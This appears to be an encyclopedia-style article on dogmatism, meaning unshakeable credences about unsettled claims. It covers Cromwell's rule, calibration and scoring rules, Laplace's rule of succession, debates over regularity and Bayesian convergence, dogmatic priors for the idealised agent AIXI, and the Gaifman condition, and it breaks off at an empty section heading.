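# Dogmatism in learned systems about open mathematical and empirical questions

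## What counts as dogmatism about an open question

In the study of reasoning under uncertainty, dogmatism is the fault of being so nearly certain of an unsettled claim that evidence cannot change one's confidence in it. Statisticians encountered the problem when they asked how people should revise probabilities in light of data, and logicians encountered it again when they tried to assign probabilities to mathematical sentences. It now arises with language models, which readily give probabilities for unproved conjectures and forecasts.

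An open question here is a definite claim that nobody has yet proved, refuted or checked by observation. Some are mathematical (a conjecture without a proof) and some empirical (whether a drug works, before the trial has reported). Poor wording can keep a question from meeting this definition. When Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) tested a model on 100 conjectures in geometry, in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, they had to set aside five entries whose wording either stated no clear true-or-false claim or had lost a condition of the original problem. A question may be open because generations of mathematicians failed to answer it or because hardly anyone tried. *OEIS Open* (2026), a collection of conjectures from an online encyclopedia of integer sequences, cautions that most of its conjectures have probably had little attention. For 47% of the conjectures,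 the encyclopedia's entry on the sequence lists no links or references.

The literature covers two sorts of reasoner. A formal reasoner is a mathematically specified rule for assigning and revising probabilities, and researchers study it mainly by proving theorems about it. A learned system, such as a language model, gets its behaviour from training on data, and researchers study it mainly by asking it questions. A reasoner's credence in a claim is the probability it gives to that claim. In *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics* (1980), the statistician Lindley illustrates credence with an urn of 100 balls, 60 of them white. A person's credence in a claim is 0.6 if they have no preference between winning a prize if the claim is true and winning it if a ball drawn at random from the urn is white.

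### Cromwell's rule

Bayes' rule is the standard account of how evidence should change a credence. It is easiest to follow in odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Write H for the claim and E for the evidence. The probability of H after seeing E is P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E), and the same formula holds for not-H. Dividing one by the other cancels P(E) and leaves:

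odds of H after E = odds of H before E × P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)

The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, measures how much likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose the ratio is 1,000, which is strong evidence by most standards, and the starting credence is one in a million. The odds rise from about 1 to 1,000,000 to about 1 to 1,000, so the credence rises to roughly one in a thousand. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength raises it to about one half, and a third to about 99.9%. But if the starting credence is 0, it stays there, because zero times any finite number is zero. A credence of 1 cannot change either, because the claim's negation then has credence 0. Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* makes the same point using log odds. On that scale, 0 and 1 are infinitely far from every other credence, so no finite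 number of pieces of evidence, each of finite strength, can move a credence to or from them.

Lindley concluded that if a quantity has finitely many possible values, each should have a probability above zero. He named this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the Church of Scotland to think it possible that it might be mistaken. The rule has critics, partly because a quantity with infinitely many possible values seems to require that some of them have probability zero. For continuous quantities, Lindley asked only that the probability density be above zero everywhere.

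Lindley's own example shows that a model can give something zero probability without this being obvious. A scientist models a long sequence of ones and zeros as tosses of a fair coin. After 100 zeros in a row, the model still gives a probability of 1/2 that the next entry is a one. That prediction looks moderate, but it rests on an extreme opinion, since the scientist has given zero probability to any chance other than 1/2. Letting the chance vary fixes this problem, but the new model still fails if ones and zeros strictly alternate. About half the entries are then ones, so it keeps predicting about 1/2 even though the next entry is obvious. Each richer model allows a possibility that the previous one excluded. His practical advice was to give the simple model a probability near 1 and be ready to abandon it if the data turn out strange.

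### Three faults under one name

"Dogmatic" can mean exactly certain, with a credence of 0 or 1 in something unsettled. It can also mean nearly certain when the evidence does not support it, or failing to update, so that new evidence changes the credence far less than it should or not at all.

A reasoner that follows Bayes' rule cannot update once it is exactly certain. Learned systems don't have to follow this rule. A language model may answer "100%" and then "70%" after a user gives a counterargument, so the 100% was an overstatement rather than a fixed conviction. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) allows something similar in formal reasoners. If a reasoner can move away from a probability of 0 or 1, the paper requires only that it not stay stuck there on statements that lack a proof or disproof. A system can also fail to update without assigning an extreme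 probability, as with the coin.

Unsupported near-certainty is the hardest of these to diagnose, because the size of a credence doesn't show whether the evidence supports it. A credence of 99.9999% that a particular lottery ticket will lose may be exactly right. A critic therefore has to say what the evidence was and how much confidence it justifies. Some credences, though, are so small that they are in practice no different from zero. Two independent pieces of thousand-to-one evidence are enough to raise a credence of one in a million to even odds, but a credence of 10 to the power −100 would need 34 of them, and few questions ever yield that many. A credence that low in an unsettled claim is also dogmatic, even though Bayes' rule allows it to be revised in principle.

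(In the epistemology of perception "dogmatism" means something else, the view, as Jehle and Weatherson (2012), in *Dogmatism, Probability and Logical Uncertainty*, describe it, that seeming to see that something is so can justify believing it without prior reason to trust one's eyes.)

### Truth, resolution and status

A person who says "I'm 95% confident about that conjecture" might mean several things. The Riemann hypothesis is a good case for distinguishing them because its situation changed recently. It is the 1859 conjecture that all the zeta function's zeros that encode how the prime numbers are distributed lie on a single line.

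Credence in truth is the probability that the hypothesis is true. Credence in resolution is the probability that some particular solver, with some particular amount of effort, will prove or refute it. Simple bookkeeping connects them:

P(resolved) = P(true) × P(solver proves it | true) + P(false) × P(solver refutes it | false)

Suppose, using invented figures, that in the summer of 2026 someone thought the hypothesis 95% likely to be true, and gave a certain model a 1% chance of proving it if true and a 2% chance of refuting it if false. That person should have put the chance of a resolution at just over 1%, which is consistent with 95% confidence in the hypothesis. That August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that a staff member had asked its model Claude to work on the hypothesis. Claude failed to resolve it but made progress on a related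 problem. The failure was a reason to lower one's credence that this model would succeed on another try, but almost no reason to doubt the hypothesis.

A person's or system's belief about whether a question is open or settled can go out of date. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* described the Riemann hypothesis as "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". In the same week, on November 20, Levent Alpöge released a proof of 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The statement and the proof are both correct, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which appeared the next day. A language model that cannot search the web and whose training data stop in August will go on calling the hypothesis open, though its credence in the hypothesis may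 have been sensible all along.

Mistakes about whether a problem is open are common enough to spoil experiments. The model that Khaitan and colleagues tested included five solved problems in its own list of open ones. *OEIS Open* proposes dropping from its collection any conjecture resolved before a model's training data end, and comparing models on what remains. The opposite mistake, believing that an open problem has been solved, makes dogmatism harder to detect. Suppose a system gives a conjecture 100% because it wrongly believes that a published proof exists. Its confidence would be reasonable if the proof existed, and a literature search would correct the mistake. A search would not correct a system that already knows the conjecture is unproved and still gives it 100%.

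### Measuring confidence against outcomes

Calibration is agreement between the probabilities a forecaster states and how often the claims come true. If a forecaster is calibrated, about 70% of the claims given a probability of 70% come true, and likewise at every other level. Researchers usually measure miscalibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the claims into bands by stated probability, find the gap in each band between the average stated probability and the share that came true, and average the gaps, weighting each band by its number of claims. If 45 of 60 claims given 90% come true (75%), and 24 of 40 claims given 60% come true (60%), the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

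AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen true claim received a higher credence than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting one half. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For forecasts of success in solving problems, "solved" and "unsolved" replace "true" and "false". AUROC depends only on the order of the credences, so compressing them all into the range between 99.99% and 100% while keeping their order would not change it. It therefore cannot detect dogmatism, though it is useful for deciding which problem to attack first.

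Calibration has limits too. A forecaster who gives every claim the overall average rate is calibrated, but the forecasts don't separate likely claims from unlikely ones. A reasoner's own expectation of being calibrated is little reassurance. Lindley cites a theorem by the statistician Philip Dawid that every Bayesian assigns probability one to being calibrated. The scientist with the fair-coin model also expects to be calibrated, because 100 zeros in a row are extremely improbable under that model. Rare, severe errors barely affect ECE. If a system assigns 100% to 1,000 claims and one is false, its ECE is only 0.001.

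Scoring rules grade each forecast separately. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 for true and 0 for false. The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster assigned to the actual outcome. Lower is better for both. Both are also strictly proper, which MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, defines to mean that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting their actual credence. For the Brier score, if the forecaster's actual credence is q and they report x, the expected score is q(1 − x)² + (1 − q)x². Its slope in x is 2(x − q), so the minimum is at x = q.

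Honest reporting is the best strategy under either rule, but the rules differ enormously in how heavily they penalize false certainty. Suppose three forecasters give probabilities of 99%, 99.9999% and 100% to a claim that turns out to be false.

| Credence in the false claim | Log score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 4.6 | 0.98 |
| 99.9999% | 13.8 | 1.00 (just under) |
| 100% | infinite | 1 |

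On the Brier score, the forecaster who was absolutely certain did about 2% worse than the one who left a 1% doubt. On the log score, the certain forecaster's average can never recover, however many later forecasts succeed. Going from 99% to 99.9999% confidence improves the expected Brier score if the real chance of error is below about 1 in 200, while the threshold for the log score is about 1 in 900. Neither threshold is the correct one, but a forecaster can have a respectable average Brier score despite a handful of absolute certainties that were wrong. Developers face the same choice between rules when they use scores as training rewards.

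### Why mathematics is a special case

A tossed coin could have landed either way, but a conjecture's truth value is already fixed, and finding it requires no new observation of the world. Garrabrant and colleagues compare two ways of not knowing what a computer will output. You may not have seen the input, or you may know both the input and the program but not have done the calculation, as when the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even. More thinking resolves only the second kind of ignorance, called logical uncertainty, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) defines as uncertainty about the consequences of one's own beliefs. MacFie calls it deductive uncertainty and attributes it to limited reasoning ability rather than missing data.

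Ordinary probability theory does not allow uncertainty about mathematical truths. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" logically implies that it is, since a truth of arithmetic follows from anything. The laws of probability require that if A implies B, B is at least as probable as A. So a coherent reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, before calculating anything. For unproved theorems, the standard theory therefore requires extreme credences that look like dogmatism in a person.

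The exact wording of Cromwell's rule therefore matters. In *Cromwell's Law*, Understanding Uncertainty follows a later book of Lindley's in reserving probability 1 for what logic can demonstrate to be true. Read literally, that would let someone give a conjecture 100% on a hunch, as long as a proof existed, even if nobody had found it. Lindley's own practice suggests a stricter reading. In 1980 he wrote that for most people the probability that the millionth digit of π is a 7 is 0.1, and he made an exception to the rule only for what lengthy, accurate calculation establishes. Garrabrant and colleagues explicitly reserve extreme probabilities for statements that someone has *proved* true or false.

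A drawback of the stricter reading is that Bayes' rule no longer covers every change of mind. Lindley imagines a scientist who assigns probabilities to two claims and then works out, by logic alone, that they cannot both be true. If the probabilities were 0.7 and 0.6, the scientist has to reduce their sum to at most 1, but the two numbers don't determine how much to lower each one. Mathematical evidence raises a similar difficulty. When Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between primes, Garrabrant and colleagues felt tempted to raise their credence in the twin prime conjecture, and asked by how much. To apply Bayes' rule, they would need to know how likely Zhang's theorem would be if the conjecture were false, and that situation is impossible if the conjecture is true.

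A conjecture may also turn out to be independent of the usual axioms, meaning that they neither prove nor refute it. Gödel showed that if a consistent system of axioms is strong enough for arithmetic and a computer can list its axioms, there are sentences it neither proves nor refutes. MacFie points out that a bet on such a sentence may never pay out, so he restricts his theory to problems that some procedure can decide.

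Even when an open question is settled, one answer is poor evidence about the reasoner. *What's the probability of the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2017), a short essay on the same theme, treats a credence as the output of an algorithm that approximates the truth within limited computing time. The best such algorithm for a single conjecture is trivial. It prints 1 if the conjecture is true and 0 if it is false, without doing any mathematics. Anyone who was absolutely certain of the Riemann hypothesis in August 2026, with or without good reasons, had a perfect score on both rules by the end of November, but their confidence may still have been dogmatic. Finding out would require checking how the same habits of judgement did on many other conjectures, including some that turned out to be false.

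## Prior probabilities that no evidence can move

Lindley's scientist with the fair coin went wrong by excluding every chance except one half. A second scientist, watching a process that has so far only succeeded, might try to exclude nothing by treating every chance of success between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Under this seemingly open-minded prior, the claim that the process always succeeds still has probability zero, and no run of successes, however long, can raise it.

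### Laplace's rule of succession

Write p for the unknown chance of success on each trial. Given p, the probability of m successes in a row is p^m. Averaging this over the uniform prior means integrating p^m from 0 to 1, which gives 1/(m + 1). In the same way, m + 1 successes in a row have probability 1/(m + 2). Dividing the latter by the former gives the probability of one more success after m:

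P(next trial succeeds | m successes) = (m + 1)/(m + 2)

This is Laplace's rule of succession. For a longer stretch, the same division gives:

P(next n trials all succeed | m successes) = (m + 1)/(m + n + 1)

After 999 successes, the next trial has a 0.999 probability of succeeding. The probability that the next 1,000 trials all succeed is only 1/2, and for the next million it is about 1 in 1,000. The probability that the next n trials all succeed tends to 0 as n grows. The universal law that every trial succeeds implies success in all of the next n trials, so it cannot be more probable than a run of any length. The law therefore has probability 0, however many successes have been observed.

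A uniform prior over p, the chance of success on each trial, gives zero probability to an endless run of successes. Such a run has positive probability only if p is exactly 1, and a uniform prior spreads probability over a continuum, so no single value of p gets any. Lindley's version of Cromwell's rule for continuous quantities doesn't exclude this prior, because the prior's density is above zero everywhere, including at 1.

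The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probability and Induction* describes a different objection to the rule, made by Keynes. The derivation treats the probability of success as unknown, with all values equally likely, yet the rule gives exactly 1/2 before any observations (m = 0). Keynes thought this was a contradiction. The two are consistent if the unknown probability is a physical chance and 1/2 is the observer's credence, averaged over the possible chances. But Keynes was right to be suspicious, because a uniform prior is a definite opinion about the process, and someone who merely felt ignorant might reject some of its consequences.

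### Carnap's inductive logic and Popper's argument

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap hoped to derive prior probabilities from logic. In a language with names for N individuals and one property, a complete description states whether each individual has the property, so there are 2^N complete descriptions. Carnap found that giving them all equal weight makes learning impossible, because the probability that the next individual has the property stays at 1/2 however many have had it so far. He therefore gave equal weight to each possible *number* of individuals with the property, and divided that weight equally among the arrangements with that number. With three individuals, "all three have it" gets 1/4, while each of the three arrangements in which exactly two have it gets 1/12.

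Laplace's rule then follows as a theorem, and so does the zero probability it gives to universal laws about infinite populations. The law that all N individuals have the property has prior probability 1/(N + 1), which approaches zero as N grows without limit.

Carnap later described a continuum of methods, indexed by a number λ that controls how slowly the reasoner learns. For a single property, after s individuals of which k had it, the probability that the next one has it is (k + λ/2)/(s + λ). Setting λ = 2 gives Laplace's rule. For any λ above zero, an unbroken run of successes brings each prediction closer to 1, but the shortfall shrinks only about as fast as 1/s. The shortfalls therefore have an infinite sum, so the product of the predictions is 0, and so is the probability of the universal law. With λ = 0, a single success makes the reasoner certain that all the other individuals have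 the property. So when every observed case has been favourable, this continuum gives the universal law a probability of either 0 or 1.

Carnap thought that scientists could accept a zero probability for universal laws, because anyone who relies on a law relies only on its next few instances. An engineer needs the law to hold for this bridge, not for every bridge in an infinite universe. Keynes, too, read "all As are Bs" as a claim about the probability that any given A is B. This is a fair defence of Laplace's rule for short-range prediction, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether the law is true.

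In an appendix to *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959), Karl Popper argued that universal laws have probability zero in an infinite universe. Since scientists rightly value some laws over others, he concluded that they cannot be valuing those laws for being highly probable. He proposed judging theories by how well they had survived severe tests. His argument against high probability works only if the probability must be zero, but the laws of probability also permit priors that make it positive.

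### Giving the law a weight of its own

Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys had already reasoned in the opposite direction in papers of 1919 and 1921. Scientists do become confident of general laws, so if they reason by Bayes' rule, they must have given those laws positive prior probability. Wrinch and Jeffreys proposed ranking possible laws by simplicity and giving each a positive weight, with the weights falling fast enough to have a finite sum. In the 1960s Jaakko Hintikka made a similar change to Carnap's framework. He assigned weights first to general statements about which kinds of individual exist, and then to how common each kind is. "All ravens are black" means that one kind, the non-black raven, doesn't exist, so it gets a positive weight.

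To see the repair at work, put a weight w on the law that every trial succeeds and spread the remaining 1 − w uniformly over the chances, as before. If the law is true, m successes in a row have probability 1. On the rest of the prior they have probability 1/(m + 1). The likelihood ratio is therefore m + 1, and:

odds of the law after m successes = (m + 1) × w/(1 − w)

With w = 0.01, 99 successes bring the odds to 100/99 and the probability to about 0.50. After 999 successes, the probability is about 0.91. A single failure correctly reduces it to 0.

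| Prior weight on the law | After 99 successes | After 999 | After 999,999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.9999 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.999999 |

A reasoner who gives the law a prior probability of 0 makes almost the same short-range predictions as one who gives it 0.01. After 99 successes, the first gives success on the next trial a probability of 0.990 and the second gives it 0.995, but their credences in the law are 0 and about one half. It would be very hard to tell from their next-trial forecasts alone which of them was dogmatic.

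Probability theory does not fix the weight w. If w is small, dividing it by ten means that the law needs about ten times as many successes to reach the same credence. Carnap faced the same question about λ, and answered that scientists choose an inductive method as they choose a saw or a car, and may replace it if it works badly. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Colin Howson and Peter Urbach object that judging a method by experience requires a standard for interpreting that experience, and that this standard also needs a justification.

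Rival laws make it harder to choose a prior. A run of 999 successes fits "every trial succeeds" and "the first 1,000 trials succeed and the rest fail" equally well. If the two laws start with equal weights, their weights stay equal until trial 1,001. Anyone who favours the first law before then is relying on a preference for simplicity that does not come from the data. A prior also cannot give every infinite sequence of outcomes the same positive probability. At most 100 sequences can have a probability of 1/100 or more, at most 1,000 can have 1/1,000 or more, and so on. Pomatto and Sandroni (2017) note in *An Axiomatic Theory of Inductive Inference* that only countably many sequences, meaning no more than could be numbered in a list, can have positive probability, whereas there are uncountably many sequences in total.

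Gaifman and Snir (1982), in *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*, call two priors compatible if, roughly, they give probability 0 to the same sentences. They proved that, under general conditions, compatible priors approach each other with probability 1 as evidence accumulates. Evidence will therefore ordinarily resolve a disagreement between prior probabilities of 0.01 and 0.0001, but no amount of favourable evidence can resolve one between 0.0001 and 0.

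### Can every possibility have a positive probability?

The obvious way to prevent the damage from zero priors is to never assign them to anything possible. Philosophers call this policy regularity. It is close to Cromwell's rule, and David Lewis and Brian Skyrms defended it on similar grounds, as a guard against stubbornness.

The standard counterexample is a dart thrown at random at the line from 0 to 1. The dart could land on any point, but there are uncountably many points, so they cannot all have positive probability. Lewis and Skyrms replied that each point could have an infinitesimal probability, greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. Mathematicians have constructed number systems that contain such infinitesimals.

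In 2007, Timothy Williamson argued that even infinitesimals cannot give a positive probability to a fair coin landing heads on every toss of an infinite sequence. Let x be the probability that every toss lands heads, and y the probability that every toss from the second onward lands heads. The first toss is independent of the others, so x = y/2. The tosses from the second onward are also an infinite sequence of fair tosses that started later, and Williamson inferred from this that x = y. Then x = x/2, and the only solution is 0, with or without infinitesimals.

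The step from "just another infinite sequence" to "equal probability" is disputed. In *A better way of framing Williamson’s coin-tossing argument*, Howson (2019) rejects Williamson's argument that the two events are equally probable because they have the same structure. Howson also considers a version based on the usual mathematical model of coin tossing, in which shifting the whole sequence by one toss changes no probabilities. In *Regularity and infinitely tossed coins*, he argues that once infinitesimals are allowed, this shift property fails and regularity still holds. That position is consistent, but it has the odd implication that two runs of the same fair coin, one starting a toss later, would differ in their probability of coming up all heads.

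Hájek's *Staying Regular?* makes a more general objection. Even with infinitesimals, a probability function has a fixed set of values, and Alexander Pruss proved that regularity fails if the possibilities outnumber the values. Defenders can add more values, but opponents can then describe a larger space of possibilities, and Hájek compares the result to an arms race that the opponents can always win. He accepts that zero probabilities cause problems. The probability that the dart landed on ½, given that it landed on ½, ought to be 1, but the usual formula gives 0/0. A free ticket that pays a million dollars if the dart lands on ½ has an expected value of zero, although it can only make its holder better off. He proposes treating conditional probabilities as basic rather than defining them as ratios.

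Infinitesimals do little to solve the problem of dogmatism. Easwaran (2014), in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, points out that they are as immovable as zeros. The probability of A given B is at most P(A)/P(B), so if P(A) is infinitesimal and P(B) is an ordinary positive number, the result is still infinitesimal. Only evidence that had zero or infinitesimal probability could raise A to a noticeable credence.

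Easwaran also offers a defense of assigning probability zero. If people can learn things that had probability zero, then a suitable theory of conditional probability lets that evidence raise other probabilities from zero. If people can never learn such things, refusing to believe them isn't stubborn. This defense works well for the dart, whose exact landing point no instrument could measure, but it seems weaker for universal laws. Nobody can observe that every trial succeeds, but people do observe a million successes, and most would say that those should count as some evidence for the law.

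A more modest policy bans zero probabilities only for claims that a given language can express. Sentences are finite strings of symbols, so a language with a finite alphabet has only countably many, and a prior can give positive probability to every one that could be true. "Every toss lands heads" is such a sentence. Most infinite sequences of heads and tails have no finite description, so the policy lets them have probability zero. Gaifman and Snir work in this setting, with a language that combines arithmetic and empirical predicates, and they describe giving zero probability to a consistent sentence as "a certain dogmatism". They found that giving positive probability to wider classes of consistent sentences requires a more complex prior, meaning one that is harder to define. For any prior definable in their arithmetical language, there is a less dogmatic one that is more complex, so none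 of these priors is completely free of dogmatism.

Pruss (2021), in *A Classical Way Forward for the Regularity and Normalization Problems*, notes that the much-discussed infinite coin tosses don't come up in scientific practice. He argues that in the cases that do come up, scientists can keep ordinary real-valued probabilities and choose a prior that is regular enough.

### Certainty of reaching the truth

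A well-known Bayesian reassurance about priors is that enough evidence will correct them. Theorems of Paul Lévy and Joseph Doob make this precise for a reasoner who sees an infinite sequence of observations one entry at a time. For any definite claim about the sequence, the reasoner's prior gives probability 1 to their credence tending to 1 if the claim is true and to 0 if it is false.

The Laplacean scientist shows how weak this guarantee may be. If every trial succeeds, the scientist's credence in the universal law stays at 0 forever, even though the law is true. This is consistent with the theorem, because the scientist gave that sequence of events probability 0. The theorem guarantees only that reasoners are confident of their own success, and that confidence does not cover outcomes to which their prior gives probability 0.

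Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, turned this into a charge against Bayesianism itself ("orgulity" is an old word for pride). Suppose the question is whether a sequence of zeros and ones eventually settles into a repeating cycle. No finite stretch of data decides it, since any stretch can continue either way. Call a prior open-minded if, whatever the data so far, some continuation would bring the credence in "it repeats" to one half or more and another would bring it below one half. Against any such prior, an adversary can build a sequence that defeats it:

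1. Show data that bring the credence to at least one half.
2. Continue with digits from a non-repeating sequence until the credence falls below one half.
3. Continue with digits from a repeating sequence until it recovers, and go on alternating forever.

The reasoner changes sides endlessly and never settles on the truth. Belot proved that sequences with this effect are typical in a topological sense. One can picture that sense as a game in which two players take turns adding blocks of digits: a set of sequences is typical if the player who moves second can always steer the result into it. (Typical in this sense doesn't mean probable. A typical set can have probability zero under a fair coin.)

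Belot grants that open-minded non-Bayesian methods fail just as widely, but he objects that a Bayesian must be certain of not failing. Someone might sensibly adopt a prior as the best available and still think it has some chance of failing, but no prior for this problem lets a Bayesian believe that.

Belot anticipated two replies from Bayesians. The first is that the troublesome sequences are sceptical fantasies, like the hypothesis that life is a dream. Belot answers that here the observations eventually rule out every false sequence, so nothing about the true one stays hidden. The second reply is to forbid open-minded priors. But then someone studying a physical system that may be chaotic or periodic would have to believe that some finite set of observations could settle the question permanently.

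Other replies narrow the problem. Huttegger (2015), in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds*, argues that the worry largely disappears if we consider learning from a large but finite number of observations. This seems right in practice, because the certainty applies only in the infinite limit, and at any finite stage a reasoner can give positive probability to still being badly wrong. *Pride and Probability*, a later paper in the same debate, shows that convergence to the truth is typical, in Belot's sense, for several classes of question, but that every sufficiently complex class contains questions for which it isn't.

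Adam Elga's reply gives up an axiom. The convergence theorems assume countable additivity, the rule that the probability of an infinite list of mutually exclusive possibilities is the sum of their separate probabilities. Without it, a Bayesian can coherently doubt that their opinions will converge. A simple example shows the cost. Give probability 1/2 to "every trial succeeds", and spread the other half over the possible dates of the first failure so evenly that each date gets probability 0. Only a prior that breaks countable additivity can do this. Any finite run of successes then eliminates only dates that had no probability, so the law stays at exactly 1/2 after a thousand successes or a trillion. The reasoner is modest about the law and also completely unable to learn about it. (This prior also breaks the Gaifman condition, which ties a law's probability to the limit of the probabilities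 of its finite stretches.)

Pomatto and Sandroni proved that some drawback of this kind is general. They consider a reasoner who gives positive probability to each of countably many laws and to there being no law. Without countable additivity, there is some lawful sequence on which the reasoner never becomes nearly sure that a law holds, or never becomes nearly sure which law it is, even assuming that one holds. With countable additivity, the reasoner eventually becomes nearly sure of both on every lawful sequence. Even without countable additivity, long exposure to a pattern makes the reasoner confident that it will continue for any fixed, finite stretch.

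### When the reasoner chooses what to observe

The discussion so far has assumed that evidence arrives regardless of what the reasoner believes. An agent that acts on its beliefs also affects what evidence it sees, which can make even a prior that gives every hypothesis a nonzero probability impossible to correct.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proved this for AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI gives positive probability to every computable environment, updates by Bayes' rule, and always takes the action with the highest expected future reward. No computer could run it exactly, but it serves as a theoretical standard for perfect learning.

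Their construction starts from any computable policy, however foolish. It adds an environment, called "hell", that behaves just like AIXI's ordinary mixture of environments as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. The new prior puts, for example, 99% of the probability on hell and 1% on the ordinary mixture. Every computable environment still has positive probability, because the ordinary mixture includes them all.

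Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Under the hell hypothesis, which has probability 0.99, the agent gets no reward if it deviates from the policy. Otherwise it gets at most 1, so the expected reward for deviating is at most 0.01. The agent follows the policy as long as it expects more than that from doing so. While it does, hell and the ordinary mixture predict the same observations, so the likelihood ratio is 1 at every step and the credence in hell stays at 99%. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior.

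A probability of 99% is less extreme than those in the previous examples. A single deviation followed by any positive reward would disprove the agent's belief that deviating leads to hell, but the agent never deviates. In a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted binary digit, a policy that gets only every third digit right averages 1/3. An agent with a dogmatic prior favoring this policy will stick to it, though random guessing would average 1/2. An agent choosing among slot machines can stay with a poor one indefinitely, provided that it pays something. The agent may still be learning well in one respect, since its estimates of its own policy's reward converge to the truth, but it makes errors about the actions it doesn't take.

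The result extends to Bayesian agents in general, with exceptions. The threat does not work on an agent that cares only about its next reward. It also fails in certain environments where no mistake is permanent, if the agent looks far enough ahead. Leike and Hutter regard dogmatic priors as unnatural, but they know of no accepted test for a natural one. Choosing a prior over a whole class of environments therefore raises the same problem as choosing w.

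The usual remedy is to make the agent explore. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) suggests Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws an environment at random according to its current credences and acts for a while as if that environment were real. With 1% credence in the ordinary mixture, the agent would ignore the threat of hell after about one draw in a hundred. But exploration can be dangerous. One exploring agent that Leike and Hutter discuss has to take actions that it believes are very likely to lose it a great deal of reward, and if the threat is real, its first deviation permanently ends all reward.

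## The Gaifman condition and certainty about arithmetic

The previous section's priors concerned tosses, trials and other observations. In arithmetic, a finite calculation settles whether 1,000,002 is the sum of two primes, but a general claim about numbers covers infinitely many such calculations, so mathematicians can be unsure of it for centuries. A rule linking the probability of the general claim to the probabilities of its instances would be useful. The best-known such rule, the Gaifman condition, works well for observations but rules out any uncertainty about arithmetic.

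### Probabilities on sentences

In papers dating from 1956, the philosopher Hilary Putnam made two demands on any inductive logic. Its language should be rich enough to express scientific hypotheses, and its probabilities should be accessible, because he thought of an inductive logic as the design for a machine that learns from data. In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026), a rich language includes at least arithmetic, and accessible probabilities are ideally ones that a computer can calculate. The paper shows that the two demands conflict.

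A probability on sentences gives every sentence of a formal language a number from 0 to 1. The axioms below are those of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. The probabilities must follow two basic rules:

- If the axioms prove A, then P(A) = 1.
- If the axioms prove that A and B are not both true, then P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

It follows that P(not A) = 1 − P(A), and that B is at least as probable as A if the axioms prove that A implies B.

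What the axioms can settle depends on a sentence's form. The examples below use Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and the twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2.

| Form | Example | If true, do the axioms prove it? | If false, do the axioms refute it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite check | 10 is the sum of two primes | Always | Always |
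| There is an n | Some even number above 2 is not the sum of two primes | Always | Not always |
| For all n | Every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes | Not always | Always |
| For all n there is an m | Above every n there is a prime m with m + 2 also prime | Not always | Not always |

If Goldbach's conjecture is false, some even number is a counterexample, and a long enough calculation will prove that it is one. If the conjecture is true, the axioms prove each instance separately, but they may not prove the general statement. A counterexample to the twin prime conjecture would be a number above which there are no more twin primes, and no finite calculation can check that directly. (Logicians write Σ1 for "there is an n", Π1 for "for all n" and Π2 for "for all n there is an m".)

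### What the condition requires

Haim Gaifman introduced his condition in 1964, and Dana Scott and Peter Krauss named it after him in 1966. For any property F of numbers:

P(for all n, F(n)) = the limit, as n grows, of P(F(0) and F(1) and … and F(n))

In other words, a general claim should be worth exactly what its instances are worth together. There is an equivalent version for existence claims:

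P(there is an n with F(n)) = the limit, as n grows, of P(F(0) or F(1) or … or F(n))

The basic rules of probability already guarantee that a general claim is no more probable than any finite run of its instances, because it implies each run. The Gaifman condition adds that the claim can't be less probable than the limit of those probabilities as the runs get longer. Suppose a law has probability 0.3, while the probability that the first n cases all obey it falls towards a limit of 0.5 as n grows. The remaining 0.2 is the probability of a strange possibility in which every numbered case obeys the law but the law is false.

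This gap makes the law impossible to learn fully. Because the law implies its instances, Bayes' rule gives:

P(law | first n cases obey it) = P(law) / P(first n cases obey it)

With these figures, the credence rises towards 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 but never exceeds it, however many cases come in. Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, proved that credence in a law tends to 1 as favourable cases accumulate if and only if the law has a positive prior probability and there is no gap. Laplace's uniform prior has no gap, since the law's probability and the limit are both 0, but it fails the requirement of a positive prior. The repaired prior, which reserves a weight w for the law, meets both requirements, since a run of m successes has probability w + (1 − w)/(m + 1), which tends to w.

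The condition is also hard to reject if the numbered cases are all the cases there are. "All swans are white" then means that the first swan is white, the second is white, and so on. Mercier and colleagues prove that the Gaifman condition follows if every interpretation of the language under consideration contains only the named individuals and the basic rules hold relative to those interpretations. They also mention a more pragmatic defence, that even if there are more individuals than anyone could list, an inductive logic only has to work for the ones people will come across, and those can be listed.

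### Why no doubt survives in arithmetic

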